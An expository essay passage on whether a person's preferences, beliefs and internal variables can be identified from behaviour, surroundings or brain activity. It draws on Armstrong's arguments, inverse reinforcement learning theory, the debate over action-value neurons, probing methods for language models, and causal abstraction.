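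The diagram doesn't fix the size of the modules either. An observer can shrink "beliefs" and "preferences" until they only carry information to the action selector, and count the rest of the agent as part of the selector. This keeps every box and arrow but leaves the preferences with no role in evaluating actions, which is almost exactly the indifferent planner again. If the observer instead expands "preferences" to cover almost all of the agent, leaving only a small action selector, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy planner. These labellings are also simpler than a sensible one, because the observer doesn't have to specify where in the mechanism one module stops and the next begins. Armstrong concluded that observers have to add structural assumptions.

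### When circumstances change

One reader of Armstrong's argument replied that specifying boundaries between modules adds very little to a description's length and can make the whole much shorter. His example was a hockey game in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. A description that lists every player's movements then has to be rewritten, while one that includes what each team is trying to do only needs an update to which net is where. Preferences would then be a natural part of any short description of people, because they stay the same when circumstances change.

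Armstrong answered that the way of dividing an agent that gives the shortest description probably isn't the one that best separates its preferences from everything else. People find it easy to divide an agent into preferences and beliefs because they already think about each other in those terms, and it might be harder for a system without that background. But he allowed that the division might be simple for such a system too, and thought the question worth investigating empirically.

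The hockey example shows that behaviour can be evidence for a variable. Something in each team's play stays fixed while the direction of play reverses, and a good short description will have a part that corresponds to it. But the description may identify this useful part without showing that it is a preference. The indifferent planner can contain the same short description with its reward still set to zero. Behaviour also doesn't settle the sign of the reward, because a team that wants the puck in its own net, and always does the opposite of what it wants, switches ends just as smoothly.

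In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says a few more observations would show most observers whether Alice wants money or Bob, but only because those observers share assumptions about how people behave. They could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. However, an agent could want love and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. Nobody would take this agent for a normal human, but that judgement comes from the observers' assumptions.

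Armstrong is fairly optimistic for this reason. He thinks researchers could extract the assumptions people already make about each other and build them into a learning system. A commenter objected that those assumptions are just as unidentifiable as the preferences. Armstrong conceded that extracting them is no easier, but he thinks both tasks are possible if researchers look inside the head as well as at behaviour. The commenter replied that this still requires choices about what belongs to whom. For instance, a person who is imagining someone else's wishes has wishes in their brain that aren't their own.

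### How far a few assumptions go

Another response is to accept that some assumptions are necessary and find out how few will do. A student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expect it to take two weeks, and finish late. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use this example to explain why they tried to learn the planner from data along with the reward function.

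They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who perfectly pursues one set of rewards behaves in every task like someone who perfectly avoids the opposite set. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The test used simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of walker included perfect planners and walkers that were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without random noise. The researchers used a neural network as the planner. To apply the assumption of near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal walker, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the actual walkers. The score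 was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learn both parts, with no near-optimal start | 2.6% |
| Assume the walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the walker is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn both parts, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

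So one rather weak assumption made the difference between near-total failure and a fairly good result. Without the near-optimal start, the method scored exactly 2.6% for all twelve kinds of walker, which suggests that its inferred rewards, much like the indifferent planner's, had little to do with any of them. Yet this version was better at predicting the optimal walker's moves, even in changed surroundings. In a test reported in the paper's appendix, Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same. The version without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of the optimal walker's moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that had one.

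Learning the planner also lowered scores for some walkers. For the optimal walker, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, compared with about 86 or 87% for the learned planners. The formula also beat them for every biased walker that made no random errors, although it took no account of the biases. Random errors lowered the formula's score more than the biases did. For the noisily rational walker, it scored only 8.7%, while the two learning methods at the bottom of the table each scored about 91%.

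All of this was simulated, and the researchers built most of the walkers to be fairly good at their task. They acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the first assumption. The best method also used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. For people, somebody would have to supply those known rewards.

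### What stays unknown about a rational person

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids Theorem 1 by fixing the planner in advance. It usually assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions. Even then, the reward function is only partially identifiable, so behaviour narrows down the candidates but doesn't determine which one is right.

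Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty by counting. If Felix is a little erratic, two numbers describe his behaviour: his probability of eating when hungry and his probability of eating when tired. These can't determine a model of his mind, which needs at least nine numbers: four rewards, four beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a discount factor γ for future rewards.

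Suppose that the observer knows Felix's beliefs and discount factor, so that only the rewards are missing. They are still not fixed. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the situation that follows and E is the average over the possibilities. Over a series of steps, the amount added for arriving in a situation cancels the amount subtracted for being there. All that remains is the term for the starting situation, which no action can change. This is called potential shaping, and it leaves behaviour exactly as it was.

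Suppose eating when hungry makes Felix tired, sleeping when tired makes him hungry, and the other actions leave him as he was. Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 0 for hungry and 2 for tired.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat when hungry | 1 | 2.8 |
| Sleep when hungry | 0 | 0 |
| Eat when tired | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sleep when tired | 1 | −1 |

With the original rewards, Felix enjoys both his meals and his sleep. With the shaped rewards, he dislikes sleeping and does it only because he will wake up hungry and enjoy his food. His behaviour is the same in both cases. But suppose he goes on a drip that leaves him tired and never hungry, whatever he does. He would then mostly sleep if he had the original rewards, but mostly eat if he had the shaped ones, because sleep would no longer lead to anything he likes.

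According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this kind of shaping is the only source of ambiguity in a noisily rational person's rewards, and no amount of data from the same environment can remove that ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that the rewards for cases the person never meets can also vary freely.

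Researchers often get a single answer by adding a normalisation, such as assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly. They also point out that the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action always fits as a reward function. If Felix eats 90% of the time when he is hungry and sleeps the other 10%, eating gets a reward of −0.11 and sleeping gets −2.30. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this function as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit. But as a claim about what Felix wants, it is close to the greedy account, because it gives the highest reward to whatever he does most.

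Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity is harmless for the standard human models as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where the person was observed. This may help explain successes like the one Rawat and Rust describe at Google Maps. Researchers there estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes for the same kind of driving, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

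The guarantee disappears if the consequences of actions change, or if someone uses the reward with a different discount factor. However small the change, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can then be 1 apart, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical inferred reward is that far off. Experiments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing a noisily rational person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant. If Felix mostly sleeps on the drip, for example, the shaped rewards in the table are wrong. But this method depends on the observer having assumed the planner, because the indifferent planner fits Felix's behaviour on the drip as well as it fitted everything else.

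So it matters which mistakes about the planner an observer can make and still infer the person's preferences well enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took up this question, and Skalse and Abate's later paper gives exact answers. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about how noisy the person is and still rank every policy correctly. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the person only has to take the best actions most often. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such margin for error.

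None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or the consequences of actions. People plan using the consequences they expect, so an observer who doesn't know about a person's false belief will be mistaken about those expected consequences, as when Clara wrongly thinks the café is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world as unknown to the observer, and examines which actions an AI system might take in new conditions, given its past behaviour.

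An observer who can fix one variable may be able to infer another. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and then infer their rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that did the reverse. It assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, limited the form the server's beliefs could take, and then inferred what players believed about their chances from the directions in which they served. But if a player sometimes serves to entertain the crowd, the showy serve will count as evidence of a mistaken belief about how to win.

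## Can variables be identified by what they track in the world?

A modeller can use a person's surroundings, as well as their behaviour, to identify internal variables. If something in the guard's head switches on whenever somebody enters the greenhouse and off when they leave, it is probably his belief about intruders. Under Armstrong's more general criterion, X is a symbol for x if it predicts x well within some set of environments. One measure he suggested in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable gives about another.

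The calculation starts from the uncertainty about an event of probability p, which in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty about X, measured by its entropy, is 1 bit if X is the result of a fair coin toss and 0.47 bit if X is whether an event with a one-in-ten chance happens. The mutual information of X and x is the uncertainty about X minus the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows x.

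Suppose, with invented numbers, that the greenhouse has an alarm on its door and that someone is inside on half of all nights. If every intruder uses the door and nothing else opens it, the alarm carries 1 bit about intruders, the most it could. Now suppose that half the intruders climb through a window and that the wind opens the door on a tenth of the empty nights. The alarm goes off on 30% of nights, and its information about intruders falls to

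H(0.3) − ½H(0.5) − ½H(0.1) = 0.88 − 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.15 bit.

The alarm still goes off exactly when the door opens, so it carries all 0.88 bits of information about whether the door opens. If a guard catches 95% of intruders and raises a false alarm on 2% of nights without one, his alerts carry much more information about intruders than the alarm does and much less about the door, assuming his mistakes have nothing to do with the door.

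| | Bits about intruders | Bits about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, when everyone uses the door | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alarm, with windows and wind | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Guard, with windows and wind | 0.79 | 0.12 |

These figures agree with common sense about what the alarm and the guard respond to, but they also depend on how common intruders are. If an intruder comes on one night in a thousand, the same guard with the same eyesight carries only 0.005 bit about intruders, out of a possible 0.011, and about 95% of his alarms are false. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the guard's answers are correct. A guard who was wrong every night would carry a full bit, because anyone who knew this could reverse his answer.

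### Which environments count

Armstrong describes a neural network that has learned to sort pictures in which every cat is black and every dog is white. If half the pictures show cats, the network's output carries 1 bit about species and 1 bit about colour. He argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the output stands for species or colour within those pictures, because "cat" and "black" are synonyms there. New pictures can separate the two. If they show equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs, and the network sorts them by colour, its output carries 1 bit about colour and none about species.

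A variable's meaning therefore depends partly on which environments are considered, and people who disagree about it may just have different sets in mind. Someone who thinks a thermostat represents temperature will point to a room where its reading is right, while a sceptic will point to one where the thermometer is in the sun or somebody has swapped its wire. Across this wider set, the thermostat's internal variable tracks the current in its wire much better than it tracks the temperature. A careful person would move the thermometer into the shade, so their estimate is accurate in more environments, although a clever enough adversary could still fool them. Armstrong expects even a superintelligent robot to fail in some environments. He adds that before concluding that an agent misunderstands x in an unusual environment, one should check that x has a definite value there.

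When modelling a person, the modeller has to choose which situations to include. On ordinary nights, the guard's X carries as much information about whether there is a human shape behind the glass as about whether there is a human. The two differ only on nights with mannequins or disguises, so a modeller who leaves those nights out can't tell which one the guard is judging.

### Matching the world to the mind

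The criterion takes X and x as given, and one reader of Armstrong's post complained that this assumes most of what needs explaining. In *Finding the variables*, Armstrong concluded that a high correlation can't also be used to find the variables, whether one starts from X or from x.

Suppose a modeller starts with X, the guard's judgement, and looks for the x that matches it best. "Someone is in the greenhouse" gives 0.79 bit of information about X. The match improves if x becomes "someone is in the greenhouse where the guard can see them, or there is a mannequin, or a gas is making him hallucinate", and enough clauses make it perfect. But x needn't involve the greenhouse. If there is a waterfall nearby, the modeller can record its exact state every night and define x as "the waterfall is in one of the states recorded on nights when X was 1". This x equals X on every recorded night.

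Armstrong took the waterfall example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an argument that Hilary Putnam and John Searle had each made earlier. The laws of physics take each starting state of a waterfall to a different final state. If we label the starting states with chess positions and the final states with good replies, the waterfall seems to be playing chess. The argument's conclusion is that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer.

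Aaronson points out that getting a chess move out of the waterfall would require one procedure to turn a position into a starting state and another to turn the final state back into a move. He conjectures that these procedures would have to do all the computation needed to choose the move, so a player would play equally well without the waterfall. When complexity theorists compare two problems, they generally rule out such empty equivalences by allowing only translations too weak to solve either problem on their own.

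The guard's list has the same fault. Suppose it covers 30 nights, and on the 31st the waterfall is in a state it has never been in before. The list doesn't include that state, so the modeller has to find out what the guard thinks before he can file it. After a thousand nights he has a thousand entries and still can't predict what the guard will think on the next night.

A theorem by Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson uses to explain why simple hypotheses are more trustworthy, shows how bad this is. Suppose one of N candidate definitions of x is correct, and the modeller observes

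m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

nights, drawn independently from the same distribution as future nights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all m nights will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future ones. For a thousand short definitions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 nights are enough. If the candidates are all the possible lists of waterfall states, and the waterfall has n states, N is 2ⁿ and the formula asks for about 14 nights per state. A real waterfall has so many states that the modeller would be lucky to see one of them twice.

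Armstrong therefore puts two conditions on x. Its definition should be simple, and it should make sense to someone with no direct or indirect knowledge of X. The waterfall list fails both. Simplicity alone is not enough, because "whatever makes the guard think there is an intruder" is a very short definition that matches X perfectly and explains nothing. Armstrong allows exceptions in borderline cases. If X is a person's estimate of whether a swan is nearby, comparing X with both "there is a swan" and "there is a white swan" could show whether that person thinks of black swans as swans.

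### Matching the mind to the world

Now suppose the modeller starts with a sensible x, such as the temperature, and looks for the X that tracks it best. People's feelings of heat track it rather badly, since a fever or a flight of stairs can also change them. Armstrong imagines a superintelligence with access to everything a person's senses take in. It could work out the temperature from the frost on a window or the coats on passers-by, as well as from the sensations in the person's skin. Its estimate would be a function of the person's internal state, and it would probably correlate with the temperature far better than anything the person feels. He expects this even if the superintelligence could use only the person's short-term memory or conscious states.

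A person's calculations from their senses can't carry more information about the temperature than the senses themselves do, so an ideal decoder of the senses will always estimate it at least as well as the person does. A modeller who keeps whichever X has the highest correlation with the temperature will therefore tend to choose the decoder's variable instead of the person's. If he labels it Anna's belief, he will conclude that she knows the room is at 19 degrees, even when she would guess 24.

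Researchers can sometimes decode far more information from an animal's brain than the animal uses. *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex* describes an experiment in which Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mice and calculated the smallest difference between visual stimuli that the recordings could reveal. That difference was almost a hundred times smaller than the smallest one the mice could distinguish in their behaviour. The information was in the visual cortex, but the rest of the brain apparently made little use of it.

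Armstrong concludes that correlation is good for checking variables defined in another way. It can be used to check whether a feeling of heat is a good estimate of temperature (not really), or whether a sense that someone else is in the room is a good sign that someone is (very much so). It stops working when somebody tries to maximise it by adjusting x to fit X or X to fit x. He allows one kind of improvement. When people practise estimating temperature, a modeller may use the more accurate internal estimate they develop, because they have conscious access to it and can write it down.

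### The search for action values

Neuroscientists have run into these problems while looking for something close to a preference variable. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from a particular action. In the standard model, each time the animal takes an action, the value Q of that action moves towards the result:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q),

where R is 1 if a reward came and 0 if it didn't. With α at 0.1, a value of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a reward and falls to 0.45 without one. The animal usually picks the action with the higher value. Researchers estimate α from the animal's choices, calculate both values on every trial, and look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one of them. By this method, several prominent studies had classified between 10% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, as "action-value neurons".

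Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the same method to neurons that could not have been representing the values in question. The method classified 42% of simulated neurons with randomly drifting firing rates as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It identified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did represent an action value. They then paired real recordings with action values from simulated sessions unrelated to the animals.

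| Recordings | Neurons | Classified as action-value |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing a different task | 89 | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats hearing tones | 39 | 23% |
| Basal ganglia (which include the striatum) of rats learning from rewards | 214 | 43% |

Slow drifts in action values and firing rates often line up by accident. Action values drift over tens of trials as an animal learns, and firing rates drift too, for instance as the animal gets bored or full. The standard statistical test assumes that trials are independent, so it treats one accidental match as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. Longer experiments don't fix this, and for randomly drifting neurons they make it worse, because weaker correlations pass the test as the number of trials grows.

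Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed two remedies. One is to correlate each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions, and to count it as an action-value neuron only if the correlation with its own session is unusually strong. When they applied this test to the basal ganglia recordings, using action values from the rats' own sessions, the proportion of neurons counted as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. Some of that fall could be due to the test's lower sensitivity, since it detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did represent action values.

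Their other remedy is an experiment in which randomly ordered coloured cues show which pair of reward probabilities applies on each trial. After the animal has learned all the cues, the researchers compare its neurons' firing with the probabilities themselves, which don't drift. In simulations, this method identified 59% of the real action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of the randomly drifting neurons as action-value neurons, which is no more than chance.

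Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's second criticism, after drift, was that an animal can learn which action to take without representing what either action is worth. They simulated a learner that stored a single number, its leaning towards one action, and adjusted it after each reward or failure. They gave it neurons that represented the probability of choosing that action. The standard method classified 38% of these as action-value neurons, although the learner had no action values. The probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two calculated values, so it correlates with both. In noisy data, often only one of these correlations is significant, and the method then treats the other as absent.

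One can separate these cases by testing each neuron against the sum of the two reward probabilities and against their difference. A neuron that represents the probability of a choice should vary only with the difference, while one that represents a single action's value should vary with both. This test cut the misclassified choice neurons to 5% and still found 32% of the action-value neurons. But a neuron could also represent another variable, such as the ratio of the two values or a weighted mixture of them, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that no analysis can rule out every alternative. They conclude that the evidence hadn't established that the striatum represents action values, not that it doesn't represent them.

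Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a new analysis of recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first checked four stricter tests on artificial neurons that drifted as much as the real ones. All four gave about 5% false positives, as they should. On the real recordings, three of the tests found significant numbers of action-value neurons in seven of the eight rat brain areas recorded. The fourth, the comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still a significant number in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

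Shin and colleagues think this last test may be too strict. In their experiments, the better side changed about every 40 trials, so the action values in one session resembled those in another. The activity of a real action-value neuron would then also correlate with action values from other sessions, and the test could reject the neuron.

This is a fairly convincing answer to the objection about drift, at least for those recordings. The other objection is harder to answer. Most of the action-value neurons also responded to the sum of the two values, their difference, or both. Depending on the brain area, between 0% and 23% responded to a single action's value alone. Shin and colleagues conclude that neurons in these areas carry mixtures of all these quantities.

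They also point out that a model containing the left and right values fits the recordings exactly as well as one containing their sum and difference, because each pair can be calculated from the other. The recordings therefore show that information about action values is present, but the overall fit can't show that "the value of going left" is one of the brain's own variables. In several areas of the rat brain, the activity of individual neurons matched the sum and the difference better than the separate values. More recent recordings suggest that the striatum has an even wider role. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (Nejime, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in macaques the lower part of the striatum helps to select actions as well as value the options.

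### Probes and their controls

People who study language models face a similar difficulty. A probe is a small program that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the network seems to represent parts of speech. But a powerful probe with enough training data can learn almost any task by itself, so, like Armstrong's superintelligence, it may create the variable that the researcher hoped to detect.

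*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network has learned or what the probe itself has learned. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, any success should be due to the probe. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They found that simple linear probes were more selective than more complex ones with similar accuracy. They argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given.

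*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor comparison for real language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the answer. The probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network's activity can't contain information about random labels. Activity that identifies a word is enough to look up its label, even if the label is random.

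*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a description length, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels to someone who already has the network's activity. With this measure, researchers don't have to tune the probe to get a sensible answer. Selectivity is still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Neither measure shows that the network uses the property a probe reads. Showing that requires experiments that alter the network's activity.

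### Information that makes a difference

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a criterion that addresses use directly, based on what would happen to a system if its correlation with its surroundings disappeared. Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is. If someone moved each bird to a different forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and it would be more likely to starve within the year. Rocks are also correlated with the fields they lie in, but swapping them between fields doesn't make them crumble any sooner.

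To make this precise, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's viability, V, as the negative of the entropy of its states after a chosen time. Living things have to stay within a tiny fraction of their possible states, so high entropy generally means death. The value of the system's information is

ΔV = V(with the actual correlations) − V(with the correlations scrambled).

This doesn't show which of the correlations mattered, so the next step is to scramble as many of them as possible without changing V. The information left over is what they call semantic information. If a creature has one bit of information about which of two places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival, only the first bit is semantic.

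In a simulation, the food was in one of five places in a row. The creature started in the middle and could eat anything within one step. It knew exactly where the food was, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But the three middle places were all within reach, so it made no difference which of them held the food. The creature only needed to know whether the food was at the left end, at the right end or in the middle three places, which takes 1.37 bits.

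Information that harms a system also counts, and makes ΔV negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its correlations with its environment were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative values as a strength, because they give a sense in which a system can misrepresent the world.

The two counterexamples to mutual information don't work here. The guard is no worse off if someone breaks the match between his judgement and the list of waterfall states, and Anna is no worse off if someone scrambles the fine details of temperature that only a superintelligence could have extracted from her senses.

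However, the criterion depends on how the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the length of time, the range of starting conditions and the boundary between the system and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that viability is less arbitrary than a goal somebody assigns to the system, because almost any goal requires the system to continue existing. They suggest making the other choices to maximise the semantic information, but leave this for future work.

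The answer can also be ambiguous. If a bird remembers two stores of food and can reach only one of them in time, scrambling either memory alone does no harm, but scrambling both does. This leaves two equally good accounts of which memory is meaningful.

The criterion has more basic limits as a way of choosing variables for a human model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately avoid the question of what internal representations a system has. Their method can show that the guard as a whole has information about intruders that matters to his survival, but not which part of him is X. Also, many of people's beliefs don't affect whether they survive. Clara will live just as long whether or not she is right about which café is open, so her belief about it contains no semantic information. A modeller could replace viability with a measure of how well Clara gets what she wants, but would first have to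 know what she wants.

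## Can looking inside the brain identify the variables?

To find out which part of the guard is X, an investigator could change the activity in parts of his brain and watch what he does. Suppose switching on one group of cells makes him raise the alarm over an empty greenhouse, and switching it off makes him ignore a burglar. Those cells then affect his response to intruders, as well as correlating with them. But the investigator still needs a rule for when a group of cells counts as a variable. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that the obvious rule is far too loose, because under it any ordinary object runs any simple program.

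### The rock and the two cells

Suppose a machine has two memory cells, A and B, which swap contents once a minute. If it starts with 1 in A and 0 in B, it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both cells hold the same value, nothing changes.

Now suppose a rock lies in the sun for four minutes. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object never returns to exactly the same physical state, so the rock passes through four different states, s₁ to s₄. Let "(1, 0)" mean "s₁ or s₃" and let "(0, 1)" mean "s₂ or s₄". The rock then goes through the machine's states in the right order, so by Putnam's standard it is running the machine. Other definitions would make it run any other machine that has finitely many states and takes no input. The waterfall argument relies on the same trick. If such readings were legitimate, every brain would contain every possible set of beliefs and preferences, and looking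 inside could not show which set a person has.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that running a program depends on what would have happened in other conditions as well as on what did happen. If a cloud had passed over, the rock might never have reached s₂. And no state of the rock corresponds to (1, 1), although the machine has a rule for it.

Chalmers then showed that a slightly better rock meets this objection. Suppose it contains a clock, meaning a part that steps through a fixed series of states whatever the weather, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever somebody sets it, like a scratch on the surface. For the swapping machine, the following reading works:

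| Dial | Clock | Read as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd minute | (1, 0) |
| 1 | even minute | (0, 1) |
| 2 | any | (0, 0) |
| 3 | any | (1, 1) |

Every state of the machine now has a counterpart that reliably leads to the right next state. Yet nothing in the rock swaps anything.

Chalmers therefore added the condition that each variable must have its own physical region. In the table, A and B both depend on the dial and the clock together, so neither has its own region. An investigator could instead read A from the clock alone and B from the dial alone, but this fails because B has to change whenever the two cells differ, and the dial never moves by itself. The real machine meets the condition. If someone sets A to 0 when the cells hold (1, 0) and leaves B alone, both cells still hold 0 a minute later, as the rule predicts.

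A few cheats still satisfy this condition. Each part of an object could keep a complete record of every part's past, which an interpreter could use to fake any program. With two parts, the records would double in size at every step and be about 10³⁰ times as large after 100 steps. In Chalmers's example with three parts, they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No such object could exist for long, but Chalmers thought a good definition should exclude it anyway, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition. He left the exact wording as an open problem.

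Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program's run, which is the series of states the program passes through. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. According to *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, even a list of consecutive whole numbers implements a trace, since one can match each number to a step. Bishop's concern was consciousness, but for a human model a trace is not enough, because it contains only what the person did. Someone who wants to help Clara has to know what she would do if she learned that café A was open.

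### One gate, two readings

Chalmers's condition excludes the rock but still allows more than one set of variables. He accepted that most systems run several programs at once and that an observer may choose which to describe. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir uses electronic gates to show how awkward this can be.

One of his gates could sit inside the umbrella robot, with one input from the belief cell and one from the preference cell. The gate emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if either input is below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. One engineer counts any voltage above 5 as a 1, and another counts any voltage above 2.5. Under either rule, the gate emits a 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, even for inputs that have never occurred. The engineers therefore agree that the robot takes an umbrella when it believes that rain is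 coming and prefers to stay dry. But on a morning when each input is at 3 volts, the first engineer concludes that the robot has neither the belief nor the preference, and the second concludes that it has both.

For another of Shagrir's gates, even the rule depends on which threshold is used to read it. With one threshold the gate requires both inputs, and with the other it requires only one.

Seeing what the output does to the arm might help. If the arm moves only above 5 volts, the first engineer's reading looks better. Shagrir answers that an arm could move slowly at intermediate voltages, and then the engineers would disagree about what counts as moving. Both readings simplify a fuller description with three voltage levels, and a modeller could keep all three. Brain cells also vary by degrees, so a modeller who wants beliefs that a person simply has or lacks will have to choose a threshold.

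### Swapping parts between two runs

AI researchers can examine every part of their systems, and they have developed Chalmers's idea into a practical test called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a small neural network that receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. The network should answer yes if the first two numbers match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches.

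The hypothesis is that the network uses two internal variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B₁ equals B₂. To test B₁, the researcher has to specify where it is in the network. One unit in the first hidden layer measures how far the first number in the first pair exceeds the second, and another measures the reverse, so B₁ is 1 when the two units have equal values.

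The researcher runs the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, where both pairs match and the answer is yes. A separate run on 1, 0, 1, 1 leaves the two units holding 1 and 0, which means B₁ is 0. The researcher then repeats the original run but forces the two units to hold 1 and 0. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if the first pair didn't match and the second did, and answer no, which it does. The hypothesis passes if such predictions hold for all pairs of runs and both variables.

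Geiger and colleagues show that one can also describe the same network by replacing B₂ with a variable D for whether the two comparisons agree, since B₁ and either of the others determine the third. But changing B₁ reverses the answer if B₂ is held fixed, and not if D is. What counts as changing one thing therefore depends on the choice of variables. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with action values, which they could replace with a sum and a difference. One reason to prefer B₂ in this network is that it has two units of its own in the same layer as B₁, while D has none there. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without such a correspondence between variables and parts, agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where each variable is.

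### When the map does the work

In larger networks, a variable seldom has its own units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into new coordinates. They copy the value of one coordinate from one run into another, reverse the map, and let the network continue. A learning program adjusts the map until the altered runs give the answers the hypothesis predicts. The score is the percentage of correct predictions on test cases that the program did not train on.

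*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof's most important assumptions are that each layer's activity still contains everything about the input and that, for any given output, some activity in each layer would produce it. An unlimited map can then recover the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's answer, and pick activity that makes the network give that answer. The map does almost all the computation, as in Aaronson's example of a chess-playing waterfall.

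The experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply the name Juana. The hypothesis being tested had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, it scored 100% on untrained networks with random weights. It also fitted two small trained networks that couldn't do the task. A larger network began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a near-perfect score from the start. On the matching-pairs task, flexible maps scored over 80% with an untrained network.

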